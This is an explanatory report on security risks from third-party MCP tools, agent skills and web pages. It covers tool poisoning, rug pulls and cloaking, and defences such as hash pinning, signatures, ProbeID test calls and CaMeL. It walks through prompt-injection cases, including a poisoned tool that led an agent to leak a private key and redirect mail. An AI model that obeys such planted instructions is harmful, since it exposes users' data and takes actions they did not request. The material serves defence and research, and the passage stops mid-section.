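# Security of third-party tools and web content used by AI agents

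## How agents take in outside tools and pages, and what can change after review

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool might fetch a forecast, search a mailbox or run a program. Outside developers publish many of these tools, and other people own the web pages that agents read. A user or company can inspect a tool before approving it, but the publisher, or anyone who controls something the tool depends on, can change it afterward. A server can also send one version to the reviewer and another to the agent.

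Much of this traffic runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agent applications use to find and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls it the de facto standard. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Agents also load skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Users find tools and skills in public catalogues called registries.

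### One request through an agent

The application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, is the "host" in MCP's vocabulary. A "server" is a program that offers tools, and the host keeps a separate connection to each one. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The walk-through in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a question about the weather in San Francisco:

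1. The application asks each server for its tools. The server replies with a tool definition for each. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition holds a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format that lists the fields to fill in. It may also hold a display title and some optional hints, for example that the tool only reads data.
2. The application merges the definitions from all its servers into one list and puts them in the model's context, the text from which the model works.
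3. The user's question joins that context. The model picks the tool `weather_current` and writes a call with the location "San Francisco" and the units "imperial".
4. The application may ask the user to allow the call. The specification recommends a chance to refuse but does not make it compulsory.
5. The server runs the tool and sends back a sentence: 68°F, partly cloudy, a light west wind.
6. The application adds the sentence to the conversation, and the model composes its answer from it.

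The server's publisher can thus put text in front of the model in two places, the tool's definition and its result. The definition reaches the model first, even if the agent never calls the tool. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, takes its title from the fact that a server can influence the model before anyone has approved a tool call.

### Skills and web pages

A skill loads in stages. According to the Agent Skills standard's own site, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instruction file into its context. It then follows the instructions, which may direct it to other files in the skill's folder, a script or a web address. In the example in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, a skill for PDF files keeps its advice on forms in a separate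 file, which the model opens only when it has a form to fill. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts form fields, and the agent can run the script without loading its code. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that only the script's output enters the context, so the model acts on the result without seeing the code that produced it.

Web pages reach the agent in fewer steps. The agent calls a fetching tool with an address, and the tool returns the page's text as its result, as it did with the forecast. A browsing agent instead loads the page in a browser, receives its text or a screenshot, and then clicks, types or follows links. Nobody approves each page individually. A user who allows the fetching tool in effect allows every page the agent may later open, whatever the page contains by then.

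### Why outside text can act as an instruction

All this material ends up in one body of text together with the user's request. Other software keeps commands and data apart. A well-built database program, for example, sends the query and the values that a visitor typed through separate channels, so that no value can run as part of the query. Li and colleagues use this comparison to show that skills lack such a separation, because the author's instructions and the data that the skill later takes in are both plain language in the same context, and the model processes them alike. Tool results and fetched pages have the same weakness. Models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a page, an email or a calendar entry, as a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog acknowledges. Prompt injection is planted text that the model follows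 as if its user had written it.

Definitions and skills are harder to guard than pages in one respect, because they are meant to instruct the model. A tool's description explains when to call the tool and what to put in each field, so a filter that removed every instruction would remove the legitimate ones too. An agent summarising a page does not need to obey anything on it. Shen and colleagues add that the description is free text which the protocol does not validate, and that the same is true of the smaller descriptions inside the input format.

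On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs, which builds security software for agents, gave the first public account of prompt injection in a tool definition and named it tool poisoning. In the company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrated the attack with a tool that adds two numbers and has further instructions hidden in its description. The coding agent Cursor read a configuration file and a private login key from the user's machine and passed them to the tool in a spare field. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary that omitted the key.

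Their second test paired the adding tool with a trusted tool for sending email. The adding tool's poisoned description now referred to the email tool, and Cursor sent all mail to the attacker's address even when the user had named a different recipient. The switch appeared in the log only in the details of the call. These demonstrations, on one product in early 2025, show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it works on today's agents.

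### What can change after approval

The notification also brought the term "rug pull" to MCP, for a server that changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs compared this with PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where attackers can upload a package and later modify it to include harmful code. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, widen the term to cover a silent change in the tool's behaviour as well. Their wider sense fits the problem better, because the description is only one of the parts that can move. (A rug pull is malicious by definition. The neutral word is drift, which takes in bug fixes, new features and every other change over time.) The parts are these:

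- The definition. An MCP server sends its definitions again whenever an application asks for them, and the new text may differ from the old. For a skill, the equivalent is an edit to the instruction file.
- The code behind the definition. The name, description and fields stay as they were, and the program does something else when the agent calls it.
- A package that the code depends on. Some other developer maintains it and can release a new version, or lose the account to a thief. HiddenLayer, a security company, warns that a skill with no harmful instructions of its own can turn harmful in this way.
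- The remote host that answers. The program on the user's machine may stay identical while the machine at the far end gives new answers or passes to a new owner.
- A document that the tool or skill links to. Reviewers who read the folder have read the link, and the text at the other end can change without any edit to the folder.
- A web page that the agent reads in the course of a task. Its owner may have no connection with the tool at all.

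PromptArmor, another security firm, examined 1,046,413 distinct skills from leading marketplaces and found that 52.1% reach a package or a web address. About half of all the skills refer to an address, and about one in eight import a package. The count includes harmless links as well as risky ones, so it measures how many skills can change from outside but not how many do.

Users may never learn that a tool's definition has changed. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can send a notice when its tools change, but an application receives it only after subscribing, and delivery is best-effort. The notice doesn't specify what changed. In the MCP documentation's sample code, the application responds by fetching the new list, updating the model's tools and telling the model about its new capabilities, all without asking the user. Developers can add a step that asks the user, but a publisher with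 something to hide can leave out the notice, and the application will pick up the new text at its next routine refresh. The tool list in the documentation's example is valid for five minutes.

#### Change over time and difference between visitors

A host can also send a reviewer and an agent different content at the same moment, depending on who is asking, which is called cloaking. Under the July 2026 specification, a server's tool list may change over time but must not differ between connections, except according to the caller's permissions (a guest may get fewer tools than an administrator). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this rule among the differences from the November 2025 version. A malicious server can ignore the rule, and it has one easy way to tell callers apart, because each request normally includes the name and version of the application that sent it.

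Detecting content that changes after review requires a different check from detecting cloaking, where a host shows different content to different visitors. Repeating the review a week later can catch a change, provided the reviewer receives the same content as the agent. This check doesn't work against a host that recognises the reviewer both times. Fetching a page as a person and as an agent at the same moment can expose cloaking, but the page may change an hour later. Whenever the agent fetches the content again for itself, there is still some check-to-use gap, the time between inspecting the content and acting on it.

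#### Local software and remote services

Where a server's code runs limits how much a user can find out about it. A local server runs on the user's machine, so the user, or an expert acting for them, can read its files, keep a copy and compare it with a later one. A remote server runs on the publisher's machines, and the user can see only its definitions and replies. The publisher can replace the code at any time, and the user may not be able to tell from the replies, because two different programs can give the same reply. The user also cannot see what the service does with the data it receives.

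Local software, however, can access more of the user's system than a remote service can. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification classes tools as "arbitrary code execution", and a local server runs that code on the same machine as the user's files and passwords. Beretta and colleagues therefore consider local servers the higher risk to the system and data access the main concern with remote ones. But a remote service's reply still enters the model's context, where it may lead the agent to misuse a tool that runs locally.

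A local server can also change more than the word "local" suggests. People often start one with a one-line command that fetches and runs a package nobody has audited, as the guide *MCP Security Best Practices* describes. Unless that command names an exact version, the next start may run new code. Many local programs also do little more than forward questions to a remote host, so the user can inspect the forwarding code but not how the host produces its answers.

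### A weather tool approved on Monday

On Monday, a user reads the description of a hypothetical tool named `get_forecast`, tries it on Oslo, gets a correct forecast and approves it. The program runs on the user's laptop and fetches its newest version each time it starts. It uses another developer's package to handle dates and gets its data from a weather host run by the tool's publisher. The description links to an online document of station codes. When a storm is coming, the agent also opens a public page of warnings run by someone else. By Thursday, exactly one of these parts has changed.

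| Part that changes | What happens on Thursday | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | New wording directs the model to add the user's calendar entries to the location field | A normal forecast; the calendar entries show only if the approval dialog displays the full call |
| Program code | The description is the same, but the program copies saved passwords to an outside address while it fetches the forecast | A normal forecast |
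| Date package | A new release of the package does the copying; the publisher has changed nothing | A normal forecast, and the same version of the tool as on Monday |
| Weather host | The reply gives a false temperature, or a true one followed by a sentence aimed at the model | A plausible number; the extra sentence stays out of sight unless the application displays raw results |
| Station-code document | New text directs the agent to open an unrelated private file | Nothing until the agent needs a code and opens the document, then perhaps a request to read an odd file |
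| Storm-warning page | The page's owner, or an intruder, adds similar text | Nothing until the next storm, then perhaps an action that the user did not ask for |

The forecast can be correct in nearly every row of the table. Snyk, a security company, describes almost exactly the second case, in which a skill reports the weather correctly while its script collects the user's keys in the background and sends them away. Rereading the description on Thursday would reveal only the first change.

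If the publisher offered the same tool as a remote service, new code or a new package would run on the publisher's machines. It could not reach the passwords on the laptop, but it could keep every location the user asked about, and the user would have no files to compare. The weather host could also use cloaking, which means sending clean replies to a reviewer and altered ones to agents. It could do this from Monday onwards, without waiting until Thursday.

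### Publisher, item and channel

A user who approves `get_forecast` may be trusting its publisher, the item under review or the channel that delivers it. Trust in a publisher, whether a person or a company, extends to versions not yet written. Anthropic relies on this kind of trust when it recommends installing skills only from trusted sources. For less trusted sources, it recommends a thorough audit, especially of code dependencies and instructions that connect to outside addresses. An audit can justify trust in the item even when the author is anonymous, but it covers only what the reviewer read at the time.

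The channel is whatever carries the item from publisher to user, such as a registry, a code repository, a web address or an update mechanism. An attacker can compromise it even when the publisher is honest. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who steals the credentials for a legitimate skill's distribution channel and can then reach everyone who has already installed the skill. In the weather example, a rewritten definition might come from a publisher who had planned it all along or from a thief with the publisher's password. The user sees the same forecast either way, but would drop a dishonest publisher for good and could return to an honest one once the account was secure.

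Agent applications tend to combine these judgements into a single decision. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most MCP clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. Shen and colleagues find that trust in an MCP server rests on its web address or local file path, because the protocol does not require proof of identity or a check on content. An address stays the same even if its owner or the code behind it changes. Hashes and signatures can provide some of the missing checks.

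Li and colleagues express the resulting mismatch for skills in set notation. *A* is the set of all actions open to the agent, such as file operations, network calls and starting other programs. *D* is the smaller set that a skill declares in its description and optional fields. The user consents to *D* and whatever text they read at installation, but the framework grants *A* for every later session. The difference, *A* minus *D*, is the set of actions that an installed skill can take without having declared them. An application can shrink *A* by confining the skill to a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network, but the skill standard does not require this. Because approval applies to the skill's identity and not to a version of its contents, anyone who later edits the skill inherits all the access it was granted.

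## What fingerprints, signatures and test calls can guarantee

Pinning ties a user's approval to a tool's exact text instead of its name. The application records the approved text, usually as a short fingerprint computed from it, and refuses any text with a different fingerprint. A signature adds evidence of who published the text. Neither method checks what the tool does when called, so a newer approach sends it test inputs and compares its answers with earlier ones.

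### Pinning a definition

Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a proposed security layer for MCP, spells out the procedure. For the weather tool `get_forecast` it would run like this:

1. The application puts the tool definition into a standard form. Programs can write the same data differently (JavaScript writes the number 1.0 as 1, while Python keeps it as 1.0). The standard form fixes how numbers look, sorts the fields and removes spare spaces, so that identical definitions give identical bytes.
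2. It computes a hash of the result with SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same one.
3. When the user approves the tool, the application stores the hash under the server's address and the tool's name.
4. At each later connection it fetches the definition, computes the hash again and compares.
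5. If the hashes differ, it shows the user the new definition and asks for approval again, or it rejects the tool outright.

Comparing fingerprints detects changes only in the fields that were hashed. Sharif includes the name, description, input format and author's web address. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, hashes the description, input format and display title, according to the source code that Socket reproduces. Both leave out the optional hints, so a server could relabel a file-deleting tool as read-only without changing either fingerprint. This would matter in an application that skips approval for read-only tools.

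Pinning also preserves the tool definition the user first approved, even if it was harmful, and the user may not have seen all of it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes text in invisible characters that doesn't appear on the approval screen but still reaches the model. If an application hashes the full definition but displays it without those characters, the hash covers text the user never saw.

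In the same work, a test server gave one description of its `list_dir` tool when the application first asked and a different one when it asked again in the same session, and nothing in the protocol signalled the change. An application that compares hashes only when it connects would miss this, so it should compare them every time it fetches the tool list. *Tool definition pinning*, the documentation for an open-source MCP adapter, describes a strict version of this check, in which the adapter ignores cached copies, checks the server's current list, and blocks the first request after a change with a message to start a new session. The adapter does not accept the new definition automatically, but it cannot tell whether the change is malicious.

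That judgement falls to the user, who may not make it carefully. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that people who face a stream of approval requests end up agreeing to all of them. Shen and colleagues describe how a publisher could exploit this by turning a harmless tool into a harmful one through a series of edits, each too small to cause alarm. Pinning flags every edit, but each approval replaces the stored hash, so the user only compares the new text with the last approved version. An application could reduce the problem by keeping the original text and showing everything that has changed since.

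The proposal SEP-1766 would have every MCP server publish a SHA-256 hash for each of its tools. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from MCP Hangar, a project that already implements the core of the proposal. Published hashes would make comparison easier, but a dishonest server that changes a tool's text can also publish a correct hash of the new text, so the application still needs its own record of what the user approved.

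### Changes behind an unchanged definition

Pinning the weather tool's definition catches only the first of the six changes described earlier, because the other five don't change the hash.

Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a stronger protection than comparing hashes. Developers copy the tool definitions into their own source code, and the model reads only those copies, so the server can no longer change the wording. But calls still go to the original server, which controls what they do and what they return.

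For local software, a developer can hash the program's files and every package they use, as well as the tool definition. This would catch both the altered program and the altered date package. The developer needs to hash the exact files, because a version number alone doesn't rule out changes (a case below shows how). This method doesn't work for a remote service, because the user cannot obtain its files. Public records don't fill this gap either. The registry examined in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) keeps no versions of tool definitions or of the code behind them.

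Many tools link to a page that is fetched at run time because its content changes, which makes it hard to check against a fixed hash. The user could save the station-code document and hash the copy, but the hash of a live warning page would change after every legitimate update. Metere lists harmful text in a fetched document as a separate threat. Such text leaves the skill's own hash and signature valid.

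### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a text is unchanged, but not who wrote it. A publisher can show authorship by signing the text with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) combines signing with pinning. In its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the publisher signs the whole definition together with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. These permissions are often OAuth scopes, which are limited grants (such as "read calendar") that one service gives another to act for a user.

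The application first rejects any tool whose signature is invalid. It then looks for an earlier approval and asks for the user's consent if the tool or its version is new to the user. If the version number is the same but the content has changed, the application logs possible tampering and asks again. ETDI leaves the handling of older versions to local policy, although an attacker could resend an old, flawed definition whose signature is still valid. Metere's scheme for skills guards against this by rejecting an older version once the application has encountered a newer one.

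ETDI also requires a new signed version whenever a tool's behavior changes, but the application cannot enforce this. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose publisher later alters the code on the server, so that it searches the user's documents for financial files while still labeled version 1.0. If the publisher sends the same signed definition as before, it passes every ETDI check. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the service's interface contract, a machine-readable list of the operations it accepts, to the definition. This would expose a changed interface, but code can steal documents without changing its interface, and the publisher supplies the hash.

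Sharif's MCPS signs individual messages as well as definitions. It gives each participant a "passport", a signed credential that links a key to a web address, and defines five levels of trust:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| L0 | No verification, as in MCP today; a passport that its holder signed counts as L0 |
| L1 | Signed messages, and a passport from any issuing authority |
| L2 | The same, with an authority that the checking party already trusts |
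| L3 | Signed tool definitions as well, and proof that the publisher controls its web address |
| L4 | Identity checks in both directions, a security audit by the authority, and a live check that the passport is still valid |

When a definition's hash changes, the default at L1 and L2 is to ask the user, and at L3 and L4 it is to reject the tool. Rejection also blocks legitimate updates until someone accepts the new hash. MCPS can also tie a signed definition to the author's address, so that an application can detect when another server offers it.

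MCPS is an internet draft, a working document that has not become a standard. Sharif published it in March 2026, and a May copy of the standards body's record lists no responsible area director. Sharif revised the draft on 21 August, which extended its expiry date to February 2027.

Signing helps most against attacks on the delivery channel. Someone who takes over a publisher's registry account cannot produce a valid signature for a poisoned definition without the publisher's signing key. A dishonest publisher or a thief who has the key can still sign one, so Sharif warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. Metere makes the same point about skills and rates their verification on a scale separate from signing. A signed skill remains "unverified" until someone with authority examines it and vouches for its effects, which makes it "declared". If it also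 passes adversarial tests, it is "tested". The top level, "formal", requires a machine-checkable proof of the skill's behaviour, which Metere called aspirational in May 2026.

### Comparing answers with ProbeID

An application can also check the tool's answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, published a method for this in October. They consider a registry in which impostors have copied a trusted tool's definition word for word, and an agent that has to find the genuine tool among them. The method works as follows:

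1. At approval, ProbeID generates valid inputs from the tool's input format, sends them to the trusted tool and stores the answers. In the main agent experiment it stored up to 512 per tool.
2. It removes fields that are expected to vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest in a standard order.
3. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly picks some of the stored inputs at random and sends them to every candidate.
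4. It scores each answer from 0 (same as the stored answer) to 1 (completely different) and averages the scores for each candidate.
5. It chooses the candidate with the lowest average. If even that one is too far from the stored answers, or two candidates are too close to call, ProbeID abstains and the application can ask the user.

The standard score gives partial credit. If one of five fields in an answer is wrong, the score is 0.2. A simpler alternative, exact comparison, gives 1 for any difference.

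### How many test calls are enough

Chen and colleagues prove that ProbeID picks a correct tool with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of test inputs satisfies

*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/*δ*)

- *m* is the number of test inputs. Every candidate receives all of them.
- *n* is the number of tools in the registry and *k* the number of impostors added, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates.
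- *γ* (gamma) is the margin. Take each candidate's expected score over all the inputs that could be drawn. Every wrong candidate's must exceed the genuine tool's by at least *γ*.
- *δ* (delta) is the chance of a wrong choice that the user is willing to accept.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

With nine candidates, a margin of 0.5 and an accepted risk of 5%, 2/*γ*² is 8 and ln(18/0.05) = ln 360 ≈ 5.886. The product is about 47.09, so 48 test inputs are enough, which means 432 calls across the nine candidates.

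The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, the chance that an average over *m* independent tests differs from its expected value by *ε* or more is at most 2e^(−2*mε*²). Summed over all the candidates, this chance is at most 2(*n* + *k*)e^(−2*mε*²). If every average is within half the margin of its expected value, the genuine tool has the lowest average, because its average is below the midpoint of the margin and all the others are above it. Setting *ε* to *γ*/2 and requiring the total to be less than *δ* gives the bound.

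Under this formula, doubling the candidates from nine to eighteen raises the number of test inputs only from 48 to 53, though each input now goes to twice as many tools. A smaller margin has a much larger effect. With nine candidates, the number rises to 189 at a margin of 0.25 and 1,178 at 0.1. Catching a tool that rarely gives false answers therefore takes many test inputs. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound for noisy tools, which shows that no other method can do much better in the hardest cases.

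The 48 tests are enough when ProbeID must choose a tool and the genuine one is present. If ProbeID may abstain, it needs 189 tests in the same example to guarantee a 95% chance of naming the genuine tool. With fewer tests, it may abstain more often, but the chance that it chooses a tool and is wrong stays below 5%. This limit applies across all checks, including those in which ProbeID abstains, so if it chose a tool in only one check out of ten, up to half of those choices could be wrong.

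In an ordinary rug pull, there is only one candidate, which is either the approved tool or its replacement. ProbeID accepts the candidate if its average score is low enough. With 512 tests and a tool that always gives the same answers, the cut-off is 0.06, and the guarantee covers replacements with a margin above 0.12.

### Results on stored answers and in an agent

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on recorded answers from real tools. They placed each genuine tool among up to eight impostors that had the same description but gave answers with altered values or a missing field. With eight impostors, ProbeID chose the genuine tool in 95.6% of 450 cases. Methods that match descriptions were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing among nine tools. In a related test with four impostors, pinning the definition's hash also did no better than guessing, because every impostor had the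 approved text.

The high score reflects how informative the answers are more than how ProbeID compares them. On a larger set of the same kind of cases, exact comparison and ProbeID both scored 0.952, and a crude check of each answer's type and length scored 0.927. ProbeID did better with noisy answers. When the researchers randomly altered about a fifth of the values in all answers, it scored 0.927, while exact comparison fell to 0.641. These tests used at most 12 fixed inputs per tool, not random ones, so they don't test the theorem.

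The agent experiment is closer to real use. It used 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark of agents working with live servers. The tasks involved mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. The researchers replaced the genuine servers with altered ones under the same names. Afterwards they sent the agent's calls to the genuine servers to find out which answers had been false. They counted a task as corrupted if the agent received at least one false answer.

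| Check before use | False answers received | Corrupted tasks | Calls refused | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ProbeID's standard score, up to 512 tests | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
| ProbeID's standard score, up to 32 tests | 35 | 13 of 16 | 31 | 8,398 |
| Exact comparison, up to 32 tests | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

ProbeID refused nothing when the servers were genuine. The counts of corrupted tasks with no check and with 512 tests each stayed the same across three full runs, while the rows with 32 tests come from one run each. Exact comparison did about as well as the full set of tests with a fifteenth of the calls, because these tools give the same answer every time and a single wrong field counts as a mismatch. The benchmark's own measure of task success was 100% with and without the altered servers, so checking only whether the agent finished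 its work would not have revealed the problem.

All 20 false answers that got past the full check came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. ProbeID's test inputs used invented names, so the genuine and altered versions both replied that no such matrix existed. The other converts batches of units. ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, and none used a conversion that the altered version got wrong. Both tools scored exactly zero and passed however many of the stored tests ProbeID ran. Better inputs would have caught them, but choosing those inputs would have required knowing what to test.

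In a further study of 38 tools, the researchers fixed their rules before drawing the test inputs. ProbeID refused every replacement whose margin in the stored tests was above 0.2. Replacements that changed only one answer in twenty passed on 14 of 22 local tools. A stricter rule, added after these results, refused those replacements too, but also every legitimate update that changed an answer.

### Real tools under fixed versions

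Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers of ordinary tools change. They recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, kept each server at the same version, and sent the same inputs eleven more times over eleven weeks. The answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

Three of the seven report weather or air quality, and their answers changed as conditions changed. The fourth recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers drifted until, by day 55, they had nothing in common with the originals under ProbeID's score, although the server's version number never changed. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the recorded versions. The servers' software kit accepts a range of versions of an input-checking library, and the error messages were worded differently after the reinstallation.

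None of these changes was malicious, but they show that a tool's answers can change while its version number stays the same, even when the publisher has done nothing. Such changes are also hard to detect in practice. Exact comparison with up to 32 tests, applied to the final round, flagged only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had only one recorded test input, which is too few to support any conclusion.

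The forecast tool from the earlier example would be hard to check with test calls. Five of the six weather tools in the 38-tool study gave different answers to most repeated calls, which makes a replacement hard to recognise. For the tool whose answers varied most, ProbeID's fixed rule accepted a version that falsified every answer. Test calls are also slow when each one has to query a remote service. In the study, 96 calls to a weather tool took about four minutes, while 512 calls to a typical local tool took less than a second.

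### What ProbeID has to assume

The stored answers must come from a trustworthy tool. If `get_forecast` was already giving false temperatures on Monday, ProbeID would use them as the reference and might reject the corrected version. A test call actually runs the tool, so some tools need special handling. For example, a counter that adds one at every call doesn't match its earlier answers. In the experiments, each round of tests needed a fresh copy of the counter, and tools that write data ran in a sandbox.

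Test calls work only if the server cannot identify them. Suppose a replacement behaves correctly on 90% of possible inputs and the publisher chose those inputs in advance. The chance that 48 random tests all fall among them is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. If it behaves correctly on 99%, the chance is 62%. A server that has recorded the test inputs can answer all of them correctly and behave incorrectly on the rest. The agent experiment sent every stored input at each check, so a server could have collected them over time. Chen and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee. Their altered servers also did not try to distinguish tests from real work, whereas a server that uses cloaking would.

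Finally, ProbeID can detect harm only if it changes the program's answers. A program that steals passwords but still returns the correct forecast gets the same score as one that only returns the forecast, however many test calls ProbeID makes.

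## Designs that limit the harm an untrusted source can do

Fingerprints, signatures and test calls all miss some changes, so anyone who runs agents for long enough should expect one of their sources to turn hostile unnoticed. They can prepare by building the agent so that a hostile source has little power over it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because language models do not keep instructions and data apart. David C therefore recommends safeguards in ordinary code outside the model, which restrict the agent's actions whatever the model has read. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

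OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion because the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on people. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 posed as a routine follow-up about staff records and worked in half of the tests. For a filter, catching such a message is much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so its software caps the refunds.

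### Planning before reading

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a harbour's storm-warning page and email the forecast wind speed to a colleague, Ana. Someone has added instructions to the page for the agent to look up the user's calendar and send it to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads these instructions also chooses the next action, so it may follow them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. The planner sees the user's request and the available tools, but no outside content. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program, which in words would be:

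1. Fetch the warning page and store its text as `page`.
2. Have the reader find the wind speed in `page` and store it as `speed`.
3. Email `speed` to Ana.

A conventional program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan. The planner never receives the page, so the planted text cannot add a calendar lookup or a second email to the plan.

The reader is a separate model that receives the page but has no tools. The plan sets the form of its answer, in this case a number. Even if the reader follows the planted text, it cannot open the calendar and can only put a wrong value in `speed`. If the user had asked for a summary, the email could end up with a misleading sentence, but it would still go to Ana.

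### Labelling data by origin

A fixed plan helps less when outside data fills in an important detail. Suppose the user wants to email a harbour office at the address given on a web page. An attacker who edits the page can choose the recipient without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore gives each value a label that records where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which might block any email to an address taken from a web page or stop private data from going to anyone without permission to read it.

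*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the plan before any tool runs. The system maps every path the program could take, then searches for one that breaks a rule, for example by sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can write a new plan. Checking in advance avoids stopping a task halfway, with some actions already taken. The system can also enforce an order of steps, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It sometimes rejects a safe plan because the map allows every loop to run any number of times.

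### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan derived from the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Trusting tool descriptions is a serious limit for third-party tools, because a poisoned definition goes straight to the planner. The application therefore still has to review and pin its tool definitions.

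Under this guarantee, outside content can also determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes. This matters more for a browsing agent, whose planner has to prepare for many screens it cannot see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, whose plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on a standard test of tool-using agents. A page could show a fake cookie notice that triggers the plan's step for genuine notices and leads the agent to an attacker's site. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

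Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labelled as public even though it depends on a secret. They built a successor, RANDORI, on an interpreter whose label tracking they proved correct in Lean, a proof-checking language. If a plan makes no exceptions to the labels, untrusted data can affect whether the program finishes, but not any trusted result. The proof assumes that developers have labelled each source correctly and placed checks on every sensitive tool.

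### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the tool results. Only two attacks were counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark wrongly scored as a successful attack. In the other, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had excluded that kind of attack from the system's goals.

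Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. The results with GPT-5.2 were:

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| RANDORI, label checks on | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |

Some of CaMeL's attack runs did not finish, so its totals are lower. The fixed plan provided most of the protection. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan. Turning on the policies stopped the one remaining attack but cut completed tasks by almost half, because many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. There were only 16 different tasks, so the gap between RANDORI and CaMeL without policies could be due to chance. The drop in completed tasks with policies on is better supported, because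 it also occurred with a second model and, on messaging tasks, with a different system, TypeGuard.

RANDORI completes more tasks because its planner can make exceptions that allow particular uses of untrusted data, such as paying a bill from a file, before the agent has read any untrusted data. Both attacks that succeeded against it exploited such an exception by replacing the file with a false payment request. When Garby and colleagues removed the exceptions for the two other models they tested, no attack succeeded, but both models completed fewer tasks.

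Label tracking also slows the agent down. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the delay as a practical obstacle for agents that must respond quickly.

### When one agent instructs another

The most recent evaluation, which Peters-Gill and colleagues published in October 2026, covers systems in which a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents. Even when each agent has its own copy of CaMeL, one agent can pass planted instructions to another. In one test, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, to be sent over Slack. The lead agent pasted a page's text, including planted instructions, into its request to the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also followed the planted instructions and sent a link to a third person.

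Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, some request will put untrusted output into an agent's instructions if users can ask for any sequence of steps. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data in separate fields. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can use the data without seeing it.

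The evaluation used a version of AgentDojo adapted to teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each model and CaMeL's policies turned off. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack. The table gives the other results, with completed tasks measured in runs without attacks.

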